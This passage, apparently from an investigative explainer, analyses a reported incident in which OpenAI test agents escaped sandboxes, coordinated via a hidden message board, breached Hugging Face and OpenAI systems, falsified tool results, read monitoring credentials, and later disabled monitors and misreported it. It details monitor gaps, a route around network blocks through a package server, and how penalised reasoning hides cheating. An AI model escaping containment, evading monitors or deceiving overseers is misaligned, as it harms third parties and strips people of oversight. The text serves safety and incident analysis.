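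The quick restart made much less sense after agents under test had taken over the server as administrators than it would have if the problem had been one flaw in one server. OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage, which probably still contained the messages. Reading them before the restart would have shown that many agents had been working together for weeks.

### What OpenAI disclosed at Black Hat

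At the Black Hat conference on August 5, two OpenAI employees, safety researcher Eric Wallace and security engineer Michael Dalton, gave the first public account of the events before July. Their talk covered the agents' activity from the first notes in May to the outage in July and the attack.

OpenAI wrote on August 26 that clearing the message board was a "side effect" of rebuilding the server, but accounts of the talk made the July repair sound more deliberate. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that OpenAI discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. Axios reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI "cleared the message board", patched the flaw and believed that it had solved the problem.

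The written version is more credible because it is less flattering to OpenAI. It also better explains the restart, because leaders who knew only about a compromised server would have thought the work was finished once the server was clean and the known flaw was closed. If they had known they were shutting down a message board, they would have had an obvious reason to check whether agents could build another one.

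Neither these accounts of the talk nor Willison's timeline mentions the sighting in May or the alert on June 27. OpenAI first disclosed both in its documents of August 26. Earlier coverage reported that the agents had been misbehaving for two months, but not that staff had noticed it twice before the outage. After the report came out, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

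### The notes that Reuters described

The earlier strange behaviour that Reuters' sources described became public almost two weeks before the talk. According to CTech's version of the story, *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, the agent left notes on escaping OpenAI's restrictions, apparently for future versions of itself. Reuters could not link the notes, or the remark about disconnected monitoring in earlier tests, to the attack in July.

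*An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a post responding to the Reuters story, suggested that the notes might be even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. It also warned that readers might be tempted to interpret the report as agents colluding across runs, and asked OpenAI for more details.

Reuters' sources were probably describing the message board from the Black Hat talk, or something that grew out of it, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The messages on the package server were also notes in OpenAI's infrastructure, and some of them told other agents how to get online. Reuters' sources said the notes were meant for future versions of the same agent, while OpenAI described agents appealing to others that were running at the time. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a note stayed on the server after the agent that wrote it had stopped running,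 and models trained later could read it.

The remark about monitoring comes from a single unnamed person, and Reuters did not report whether agents or staff had disconnected the systems. If agents did it, this was a more serious warning than any OpenAI has disclosed from before July. It was a gap in supervision if staff did it, perhaps to run a test without interference. OpenAI describes no case of either kind in its account of May and June.

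### How much was clear at the time?

In two documents published on August 26, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner, but it conceded a mistake only in the shorter one. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account, it wrote that they "should have" done so, and that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs had contributed to the incident. IANS, a security advisory firm, quotes the stronger version in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

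Hindsight arguably makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Reuters' sources said staff sometimes had more test data than they could follow. Cheating is also common in training, and OpenAI says it mostly involves finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. A team that saw agents online in May could easily have taken it for this common kind of cheating. OpenAI's later searches of its records don't reliably show what staff could have noticed, because by then the company had tuned its monitors to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack.

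This defence is fairly convincing for the May sighting, because nobody had yet seen agents cooperate in an attack. It is less convincing for June 27, when responders had already found both the message board and the misuse of the server, and hardly convincing at all for July 5. Even without hindsight, it was foreseeable that agents that had taken over a server might try again.

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times story republished by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

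The Times saw the emails, so there is written evidence of the exchange as well as the employees' recollections. The emails concerned monitoring in general and did not report a particular escape, so OpenAI could not have used them to identify which run to stop. But they show that people inside the company had recognised the risk of testing without enough supervision. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

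OpenAI explains the poor escalation by saying that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This is plausible in this case, because a network scan is a matter for security staff, while agents secretly helping each other also concerns alignment researchers, who study why models do things their developers did not intend. OpenAI is now writing rules that would require escalation when agents coordinate without authorisation or try to get past a boundary. When it published its report, it was still reviewing how its procedures had affected the response to the early warnings. It did not explain why the findings of May and June had not reached the leaders who approved the repair in July.

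## Why did OpenAI's monitoring miss the agents?

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and the table of events in its technical report lists no alert from then until July 19. Two kinds of monitoring could have caught the agents in that time. OpenAI had software that reads agents' reasoning but did not run it on the tests. It also had sensors on its machines and networks, but reports no alert from them while agents took over machines and went online through the package server.

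The evidence is stronger for some causes than for others. OpenAI has admitted some of them. Others are inferred from the fixes it announced, assuming that a company mostly adds what it lacked. The claim that staff had too much data to follow comes from unnamed sources cited by Reuters.

| Layer | Purpose | Why it missed the agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on public products | Block dangerous hacking requests | OpenAI turned them off for the test | OpenAI states this |
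| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Flag misbehaviour in agents' reasoning and actions | It did not run on these evaluations | OpenAI states this |
| Network controls | Keep agents off the internet | The package server gave them an indirect route | OpenAI states this |
| Sensors on machines and accounts | Flag takeovers and unusual logins | Coverage was uneven and probably sparse | Inferred from the fixes |
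| Staff following the tests | Notice strange behaviour | There was too much data | Reuters' unnamed sources, speaking of OpenAI's tests in general |
| Escalation | Bring warnings to people who can stop a test | Several teams shared the responsibility | Partly stated by OpenAI, partly inferred |

### The filters on public products

OpenAI writes that its product filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. They probably would have, but they would have flagged permitted work too, as the benchmark's designers found when they tried it with the filters on. With every task flagged, staff could not have used the alerts to identify which agents had left the sandbox. Turning the filters off made the hacking possible, but it does not explain why nobody noticed that the agents were hacking the wrong targets.

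Auto-review, another product safeguard, would have been more useful. Customers of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, can turn it on to have a second model check actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out. OpenAI did not use it in the tests. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI ran auto-review on some of the agents' records and found that the safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI has not published how often auto-review flags legitimate ExploitGym work, so it is unclear whether staff could have used its warnings during a hacking test.

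Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that describing the attack as an AI acting on its own takes some of the pressure off OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said. He is right about who was responsible, but a test of full hacking ability has to run without the filters. OpenAI's decision not to replace them with other monitoring is more questionable.

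### The monitoring of agents' reasoning

Before the attack, OpenAI was already using chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's shorter account of August 26, this monitoring covered many of the training runs for its most advanced models and "a significant majority" of the use of coding agents inside the company. But OpenAI wrote in the same account that "these monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident", which were hacking tests. This is the best-supported cause, because OpenAI had little reason to admit it unless it was true.

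OpenAI is less direct in the technical report, where it writes that its monitoring had focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". Training runs are research workloads, so this fits poorly with the claim that many of them had monitoring. Both statements can be true if a large share of training runs still had none.

Internal Model 1 increasingly learned to probe its surroundings during training, and OpenAI describes finding this only when it searched old records after the attack. OpenAI does not say whether its monitors missed the behaviour or did not cover that training run. If the monitors did cover the run, extending them to the July tests might not have been enough without also improving them.

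OpenAI has not explained why it left evaluations out of its monitoring. It probably did so because employees' coding agents work on the company's real code, where a mistake does immediate damage, while agents under evaluation were supposed to be locked in a sandbox. But if a company monitors agents less because it trusts the sandbox, it will be slow to notice when the sandbox fails. OpenAI now writes that its controls must be "independent" of one another, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once.

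OpenAI's version of the test lacked ExploitGym's AI judge, which might have provided some monitoring. A judge could only have assessed finished runs, but according to Wijk and colleagues, some message-board agents with small budgets had submitted their answers by July 9, two days before agents broke into Hugging Face. A judge might have rejected those answers and mentioned the message board in its reasons. It would not have raised an alarm by itself, so someone at OpenAI would still have had to read those reasons.

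### The route around the network block

On July 9, an agent that had taken over the machine running its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package server instead. OpenAI does not say whether the blocked attempt triggered a warning.

OpenAI says the controls were also supposed to address the risk of "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions." The package server was a weak point because its job was to download files for many agents, so traffic between it and the internet looked normal. When agents misused it to reach other sites, it sent the requests on their behalf.

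OpenAI had stopped giving new runs the shared login, but agents soon found that they could write to the rebuilt server without logging in. Even someone who noticed strange activity there would probably have struggled to tell which agent was responsible.

The amount of material on the server should have been easier to notice. On July 20, OpenAI copied the part of the server that held the main message board. Wijk and colleagues report that the copy contained about 20 million files and folders. Around 1.2 million belonged to the message board, and most of those were fragments of files that agents were sending each other. The great majority of the rest appeared to be related to cheating on hacking tasks.

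OpenAI reports no outage of the new server between July 8 and 19, so staff had no crash to investigate, unlike on July 5. The fixes OpenAI announced include alarms for unusual amounts of traffic on permitted connections and for any attempt to get around the network limits. OpenAI probably lacked effective versions of both alarms in July.

### Sensors on machines and accounts

OpenAI's existing security tools detected some of the agents' activity when it caused familiar kinds of security problems inside the company. They raised alerts when the agents scanned a network on June 27, caused an outage on July 5, and used accounts in unusual ways on July 19. Staff dismissed the first alert. But much of the attack on Hugging Face took place on other companies' machines, where OpenAI had no sensors.

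However, some of the agents' actions during those days happened on OpenAI's own systems, including the two sandbox takeovers of July 9. On July 13, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign logins and made themselves administrators. OpenAI mentions no alert for any of this. The table covers only key events, so it may omit minor warnings, but it would surely have included an alert that led anyone to investigate.

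OpenAI has not explained why its tool reacted to unusual account activity on July 19 but not to the forged administrator login on July 13. One possibility is that the earlier activity stayed within the package server's own software, while the later activity involved accounts in OpenAI's wider research systems, which the tool monitored.

This explanation would fit the fixes OpenAI is making. It is introducing the same minimum level of monitoring across its research environments, covering accounts, networks and the systems that manage its machines. It is also adding sensors to the machines to detect takeovers, setting up decoys that should attract only intruders, and regularly testing whether its alarms work.

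The need for a common minimum is fairly strong evidence that sensor coverage had differed between environments. It is less certain that sensors were sparse, because a company might add more after such an incident even if it already had a reasonable number. The July 9 takeovers make a shortage more likely, since OpenAI wants the new sensors to detect such takeovers. Forlini concludes from the technical report that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. That is a fair reading, although OpenAI says only that certain controls needed strengthening.

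Hacking tests are unusually hard to monitor with ordinary security tools. The agents had permission to attack their assigned programs, so signs of an attack were normal. A sensor is useful only if it can distinguish attacks on the assigned programs from attacks on anything else. OpenAI may have had this in mind when it wrote that it needed "higher-fidelity signals", meaning warnings more likely to indicate a real problem.

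### The amount of data

Four people told Reuters that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with test data, but they were describing a general problem, and Reuters did not say it had caused the delay. Tom's Hardware, crediting Reuters, listed the amount of data as one reason OpenAI took over a week to discover the breach. Fox Business stayed closer to Reuters' report. OpenAI has not given data volume as a reason for missing the attack.

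Still, the explanation is plausible, because the test had tens of thousands of agents and nobody at OpenAI could have followed all the runs by reading them. Wijk and colleagues analysed about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days and wrote that the work would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without AI.

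Staff could, however, have checked a sample. About 1,200 of the agents used the message board. If there were between 20,000 and 90,000 agents in total, a random sample of 50 would have had a 49% to 95% chance of including at least one of them. This estimate is rough because many agents joined the board late and a reader would still have had to find the relevant passage in a very long transcript. An AI model could have done most of that reading, as one later did for the outside reviewers.

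The amount of data made staff unlikely to come across the agents by chance, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had no automatic monitoring and, if anything, was a reason to have some. Cost may have discouraged OpenAI from monitoring so many long runs. The company says it is now putting significantly more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring, but it has not said that it held back earlier to save money.

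Staff also seem to have missed the sudden end of many runs. At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended the runs unexpectedly, but they could not determine what. Neither of OpenAI's August 26 documents mentions the stoppage. If staff had stopped the runs because of the attack, OpenAI would have known about the attack a week earlier than it says it did. A technical fault is more likely, and there is no sign that the stoppage prompted anyone to look at what the agents had been doing.

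### Who was responsible for spotting the agents

OpenAI says recognising and handling this kind of behaviour can require its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes much of how a model behaves.

OpenAI's planned changes suggest that nobody knew who was in charge, though the company does not say so outright. It promises to give each concern a clear owner and to specify which teams must take part in a response. It will also decide who can pause a test, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Some of these rules may have existed already, since OpenAI describes the changes as building on an earlier response plan.

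The split between teams probably mattered little between July 8 and the alert on July 19, because OpenAI reports no warning in that period that one team could have failed to pass on to another. The split had caused harm earlier, when the leaders who handled the July repair did not hear about the first message board. OpenAI lists no extra monitoring of the server among the repairs, although agents had just taken over the old one.

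### Did the agents hide from OpenAI?

The agents tried to falsify records of their actions, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. It also says the agents were "highly explicit" about these attempts in their reasoning and were almost always trying to fool the test's automatic grader. If they had successfully hidden what they were doing, better monitoring coverage might not have helped.

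Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts they had received from OpenAI and found small falsifications in about 7% of them, at least 96 in all. In these places, the transcript shows a command and a result that did not come from it.

The two findings are compatible if OpenAI means only that no agent altered an existing log. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to change earlier entries but none that succeeded. In the 96 transcripts, the log accurately recorded what the agent's tools returned, but those results were false. A monitor reading the same transcripts would have seen the same false results. It is also possible that OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one it gave the reviewers. Unless it is clear which record OpenAI meant, its statement is too reassuring, because an unaltered log can still give a false picture of what an agent did.

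The falsifications were too limited to explain why OpenAI noticed nothing. The ones the reviewers found were all small, obvious tests of whether the trick worked, and the agents' preparations for them were visible in the same transcripts. None hid the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers also looked for evidence that agents were trying to disguise their reasoning and found none. A monitor could have flagged the attack without uncovering a hidden plan, because one agent wrote, in a passage that OpenAI later published, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token".

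The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a check was blocking their next step. They rarely wrote about deceiving people. In the clearest cases, they attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files at Hugging Face. Those descriptions might have slowed Hugging Face's staff, but they did not affect what OpenAI could see in its own records.

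No agent warned a human about the attack either, including those that disapproved of it. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered reporting what other agents were doing. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user."

The outside review could have missed more skilful falsifications, and GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the searching. Ajeya Cotra, one of the reviewers, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the reviewers did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this. Ryan Greenblatt, another reviewer, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The review covered nothing after July 13, so for the six days before the alert, the only evidence that tampering did not affect OpenAI's logs is the company's own statement.

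The timing is evidence against concealment as the main reason OpenAI missed the agents. They were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8. The first method of falsification that spread among them did not appear until the afternoon of July 9, when they had already been online for more than a day without OpenAI noticing.

Axios reports that on July 19, agents read secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. These credentials could have helped the agents interfere with the tool, but they read them more than two and a half hours after the tool had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the credentials to turn anything off.

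### Which causes were enough?

Two gaps in monitoring are together enough to explain why OpenAI noticed nothing until July 19. OpenAI did not run chain-of-thought monitoring on the tests, and its other monitoring did not detect the takeovers or the misuse of the package server. OpenAI has admitted the first gap. The second is partly an inference, but well supported, because OpenAI describes several serious intrusions into its own systems without mentioning any alert at the time.

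Turning off the filters and giving agents a route through the package server made the attack possible, but working monitoring would still have revealed it. The agents described their plans openly in records that OpenAI was not checking, so the delay can be explained without assuming that they concealed the attack.

The amount of data and the split of responsibility between teams most likely made the delay longer. An employee might have come across the message board by chance if there had been less data, and someone might have ordered a closer watch on the rebuilt server if responsibility had been clearer. Both problems would have mattered less if OpenAI had received an automatic warning in the first days, although the dismissed alert in June suggests that a warning alone might not have been enough.

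## Could OpenAI have stopped the agents in time?

OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by stopping its hacking tests on June 27, or by leaving them stopped after July 5. On both dates it already knew agents were misusing the package server. After the tests resumed on July 7, stopping them at any time in the next three days would still have kept the agents out of Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI did not know there was anything to stop.

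### What a halt would have prevented

The table compares possible halts, using the UTC times in OpenAI's technical report. A halt here means ending all hacking tests and starting no new ones.

| Halt on | What OpenAI knew | What agents had already done | What the halt would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents were scanning its network and leaving each other messages | Reached the internet and taken over the package server | The outage of July 4 and the attack on Hugging Face |
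| July 5 | Agents had taken over the package server | Caused the outage | The attack on Hugging Face |
| July 8 | Nothing new | Got back onto the internet | All known harm to other companies in July |
| July 10 | Nothing new | Broken into a Modal customer's application, used a stranger's storage account and found 14 working Hugging Face keys | The break-in to Hugging Face's servers |
| July 11, before 16:07 | Nothing new | Taken data and credentials from a Hugging Face server | Control of Hugging Face's servers and the theft of its source code |
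| July 12 | Nothing new | Gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers | The theft of the source code |
| July 14 or later | From July 16, that an AI system had attacked Hugging Face | Finished the attack | The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on July 19 |

Ending only the run that set off the alert on June 27 would probably not have prevented the July attack, which came from new runs. The agents also got back online in July through a different flaw from the one they had used to take over the server in June, so repairing the June flaw earlier would not have stopped them from getting online that way. A halt would have helped mainly by giving OpenAI time to read the message board, where, the day before the alert, agents had begun sharing a method for getting online.

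The choice on July 5 was simpler because the tests were already down and OpenAI only had to leave them down. It could also have made the sandboxes much stricter before restarting. On July 20, OpenAI initially denied all its research workloads outbound network access, required a stronger kind of sandbox for each of them and cut off their access to the package server, which it later removed. Doing the same two weeks earlier would have interrupted a lot of other research, so postponing one hacking test would have been much less disruptive.

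After the restart, the agents took a while to do any harm. They first ran their own code in the Modal customer's application at 08:30 on July 9, about 32 hours after they got back online. They started storing files in the stranger's account that evening. On July 10 an agent posted the 14 Hugging Face keys, and agents took data from one of the company's servers 19 hours later.

From then on the attack moved much faster. Within 26 minutes of first taking data, agents had posted stolen credentials on the message board. Eleven hours later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in less than 13 more hours they went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They downloaded the source code at 00:50 on July 13, so even a halt late on July 12 could have prevented that download. But each hour of delay did more harm to Hugging Face on July 11 than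 it would have on July 8.

The attack slowed but continued after many runs ended suddenly at around 01:30 on July 12, stopping a large share of the agents, including their main coordinators. This gives some idea of what a partial halt would have achieved. Wijk and colleagues (METR, 2026) describe the attack as winding down after that. But the remaining agents collected more credentials that afternoon, from servers in four cloud regions, and took the source code that night.

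A complete halt at OpenAI would not have repaired the damage either. By July 12 the agents had left their own software on Hugging Face's servers and put some of the stolen secrets in public places. Hugging Face would still have had to remove the software and replace its credentials, and would have needed OpenAI to explain what had happened.

### What the delay cost after July 13

Some of the stolen material stayed public in the stranger's storage account for about a week, until OpenAI began removing the files after the alert on July 19. By then, Hugging Face had replaced at least two of the credentials in the files. OpenAI does not report that anyone else used the remaining credentials, but anyone who found the account could have tried.

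The agents also returned to OpenAI's own network. In its shorter account of August 26, OpenAI dates this activity to July 13 through 19 and says it ended with agents gaining full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of connected servers. A halt on July 14 would have prevented most of this activity, none of which was necessary for the attack on Hugging Face.

On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found the material for the package server's stolen signing key, along with code for forging logins. The earlier agents had left both in the server's storage, in an area that anyone on the network could read without a password. The new agents used them to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI writes that the new agents' model came from the same family as Astra, its next model, but had different post-training.

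This is the clearest harm from the delay after July 13. Agents had stolen the key that morning. If OpenAI had noticed the theft and replaced the key, what the agents left behind would have been useless six days later. Shutting down Internal Model 1 alone would not have helped, because a model that had no part in the theft could continue where the others had stopped.

In a separate run on the same day, agents broke out of their sandbox through a recently published Linux flaw and moved on to other OpenAI systems. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and five and a half hours passed before responders began stopping the tests:

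- By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys. These included the package server's master keys and credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert.
- At 15:59, they took full control of a machine that hosted the package server.
- At 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account on the package server.
- By 17:00, agents controlled part of the test itself, including connections that other agents used to reach their tasks.
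- At 17:34, an agent solved one of its assigned hacking tasks in the intended way.
- At 17:37, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

Agents also used credentials from this intrusion to create public entry points to OpenAI's cloud systems, which may have exposed a small part of those systems to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. Every step listed above came at least two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so stopping the agents within the first two hours would probably have prevented all of them.

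OpenAI has not explained why the halt took so long. The alert arrived just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, and responders first had to work out that it came from a hacking test.

The cleanup continued after the order was given. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the model family responsible, but on July 29 it found one more copy, which had little traffic, and shut that down too.

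### Would the new monitoring have caught them?

OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". If the breach began when agents first took data, the page would have come before 04:38 on July 10. The agents had not found the 14 keys by then, so stopping them promptly would have protected Hugging Face completely. If OpenAI counts from the first commands on July 11, the page could have come some hours after the keys were on the message board, but still in time.

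The claim is plausible, because even a weak monitor could have detected so many agents. Within three hours of the first request for help on July 8, 53 agents were using the message board. A monitor with only a 5% chance of flagging each agent, independently of the others, would have had about a 93% chance of flagging at least one. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing.

OpenAI's figure of "more than a day" is surprisingly modest. The agents had been online for more than three days before they first took data. A good monitor should have flagged the internet access or the message board on July 8, more than two days before the break-in. OpenAI writes that the monitor would have caught "the initial relevant activity" but doesn't say what that activity was. OpenAI may have chosen a cautious figure, or the monitor may have missed the first day or two.

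OpenAI also tested its monitors on events it already understood. It calls them "very effective" at flagging activity related to the incident, but it had improved them for its retrospective reviews using what it had learned about these same agents. Good results on familiar behaviour are weak evidence that the monitors would detect a different kind of escape. A better test would use cases the monitors' designers had not seen, and OpenAI has published no such results.

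OpenAI has not published false-alarm rates either, and they matter a lot in a hacking test, where harmless runs are full of talk about attacks. If, for illustration, 1% of the harmless runs set off an alarm, a test with 20,000 to 90,000 agents would produce roughly 190 to 890 false alarms. Staff checking that many would either keep stopping the test or get used to ignoring the warnings. OpenAI's system does filter warnings through several stages before paging anyone, but without the real rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether this monitor would have been practical on ExploitGym.

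An earlier experiment raises a related doubt about how OpenAI grades what its monitors find. In a July 20 post on models that work on long tasks, OpenAI described replaying, with new monitoring, a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved while employees were using it. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it still missed to be of low severity. In one of these cases, a model logged in to other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. That may well have been harmless, but the June 27 alert also concerned agents looking around a network, and OpenAI let that run continue as well.

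OpenAI claims only that staff would have been paged in July, and the events of June 27 are the main reason to doubt that they would then have called a halt. In June, staff received a warning even without chain-of-thought monitoring and let the test continue. A warning on July 9 would have been easier to take seriously after the takeover of the package server, but the staff on call would still have had to decide that the agents' behaviour justified stopping an expensive test.

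### Automatic review and stricter instructions

OpenAI's retrospective test of auto-review addresses part of this problem, because auto-review can block an action before it happens, without waiting for an engineer. The result was encouraging, but OpenAI does not say how many records it tested or exactly what share of dangerous actions auto-review would have flagged.

A replay also can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked. The agents rarely gave up, so they would probably have tried to get around auto-review, as one got around the network block on July 9. Some of the actions that auto-review failed to flag might have been enough to succeed.

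For the other test, OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. The rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the product's system prompt and its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The system prompt is a standing set of instructions, including one to stay within bounds. The agents in the July tests had a shorter and more general system prompt.

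A reduction of that size would be impressive for a measure that takes so little effort. Adding the instructions to a hacking test should not distort the results much, because an agent can stay within bounds and still attack its assigned program as hard as it can. But the word "can" suggests that the figure is the best result rather than the average, and OpenAI leaves out the starting rate, the number of runs and the model it tested. It is also unclear which product's setup OpenAI used, since the technical report mentions ChatGPT's in one place and that of Codex, the coding product, in another.

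Even if the instructions cut misbehavior a hundredfold, a few agents could still misbehave when tens of thousands are running. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so a hundredfold drop would leave about seven. The effect could be larger, because many agents joined only after seeing others on the message board, and there would have been fewer agents to recruit them. It could also be smaller if messages from other agents overrode the instructions. In July, one agent first wrote that it should not harm outside systems, then went ahead after another agent on the board told it to.

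### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a system that aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring finds concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Under the changed rules, they then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

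On June 27, the responders confirmed that agents were scanning the network but judged this acceptable. Under the new rule, a correct alert of the most serious kind leads to a pause, whatever the responders think of the risk. The rule would therefore have required a pause that day if the alert had been classed as that serious, but OpenAI has not said whether a network scan would be.

On July 19, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before agents had read the 956 secrets. At Hugging Face, a pause that took the full hour the rules allow would have come with time to spare on July 8 or 9. It would have been too slow on July 11, when agents were sharing stolen credentials 26 minutes after the first theft.

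The rules depend on monitoring that OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automatic investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, the monitoring covers all tool use.

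In August, OpenAI was also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responded to an alert, and said it eventually wanted shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. It has since built part of this. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. If such a system had been working on July 8, it would have stopped the agents as soon as they opened their first web page.

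OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, adds that a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This system is probably Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads that is listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page with a date of November 9. The speed is useful because agents can do a great deal in the hours that a manual shutdown takes, but the 35 seconds are counted from the order. In July, eleven and a half days passed before the alert and another five and a half hours before anyone began stopping the runs. A faster switch would not have shortened either delay.

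### The pauses in training

OpenAI has become much more willing to stop its own work. Right after the attack, it paused the use of its most advanced models on research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Later it paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The attack was only one reason. OpenAI had also found early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

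Another pause ran from September 20 to October 1, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The sandbox had failed again, two months after the attack and despite the new controls. The pause lasted eleven days, compared with about two in July, after agents had taken over an entire server. During the autumn pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

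OpenAI now trains these models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, lists what these attacking agents found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. It is better to find such gaps in a deliberate test than in an accident. The results support Ajeya Cotra of METR, who told Axios that concentrating only on secure test environments is a "losing battle" because agents will keep getting better at finding holes. That makes it more important to notice quickly when a barrier has failed.

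### When the monitoring itself fails

Agents weakened the monitoring in two cases in October. On October 3, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, the workplace chat program, and the agent took this as a reason to silence the alerts too. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program removed its monitor to match another version of the code, then falsely told the user that it had not.

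The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol in the first case and GPT-6 Astra in the second. It adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent follows its task too eagerly, but said it had no "satisfying explanation".

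The motive makes little difference to whether the monitoring works. These were ordinary coding jobs inside the company, the kind of work OpenAI was already watching most closely before July. If an agent can turn off an alert with the same access it needs to edit code, a rule triggered by that alert may never take effect. OpenAI still found both cases, and it is now trying to make monitoring harder for models to disable.

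Monitoring can also fail when a model stops writing down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. By then, a monitor that relied only on the written reasoning would have had nothing to flag in more than a third of the cases.

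Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which the model's penalty depended on its reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that tying the penalty to the reasoning caused the change. The run was small and did not feed into any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

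OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said in August that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's new monitoring has some protection against this because it also examines the model's actions and internal activity.

But OpenAI's claim about July depends on the agents having been unusually open about what they were doing. In training their successors, the company is making more use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. OpenAI does not say in either of its August 26 documents whether those graders see the model's written reasoning. If they do, the training meant to discourage cheating could also teach later models to leave any mention of cheating out of the reasoning that the monitors read.

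## What did critics and officials say, and how did OpenAI answer?

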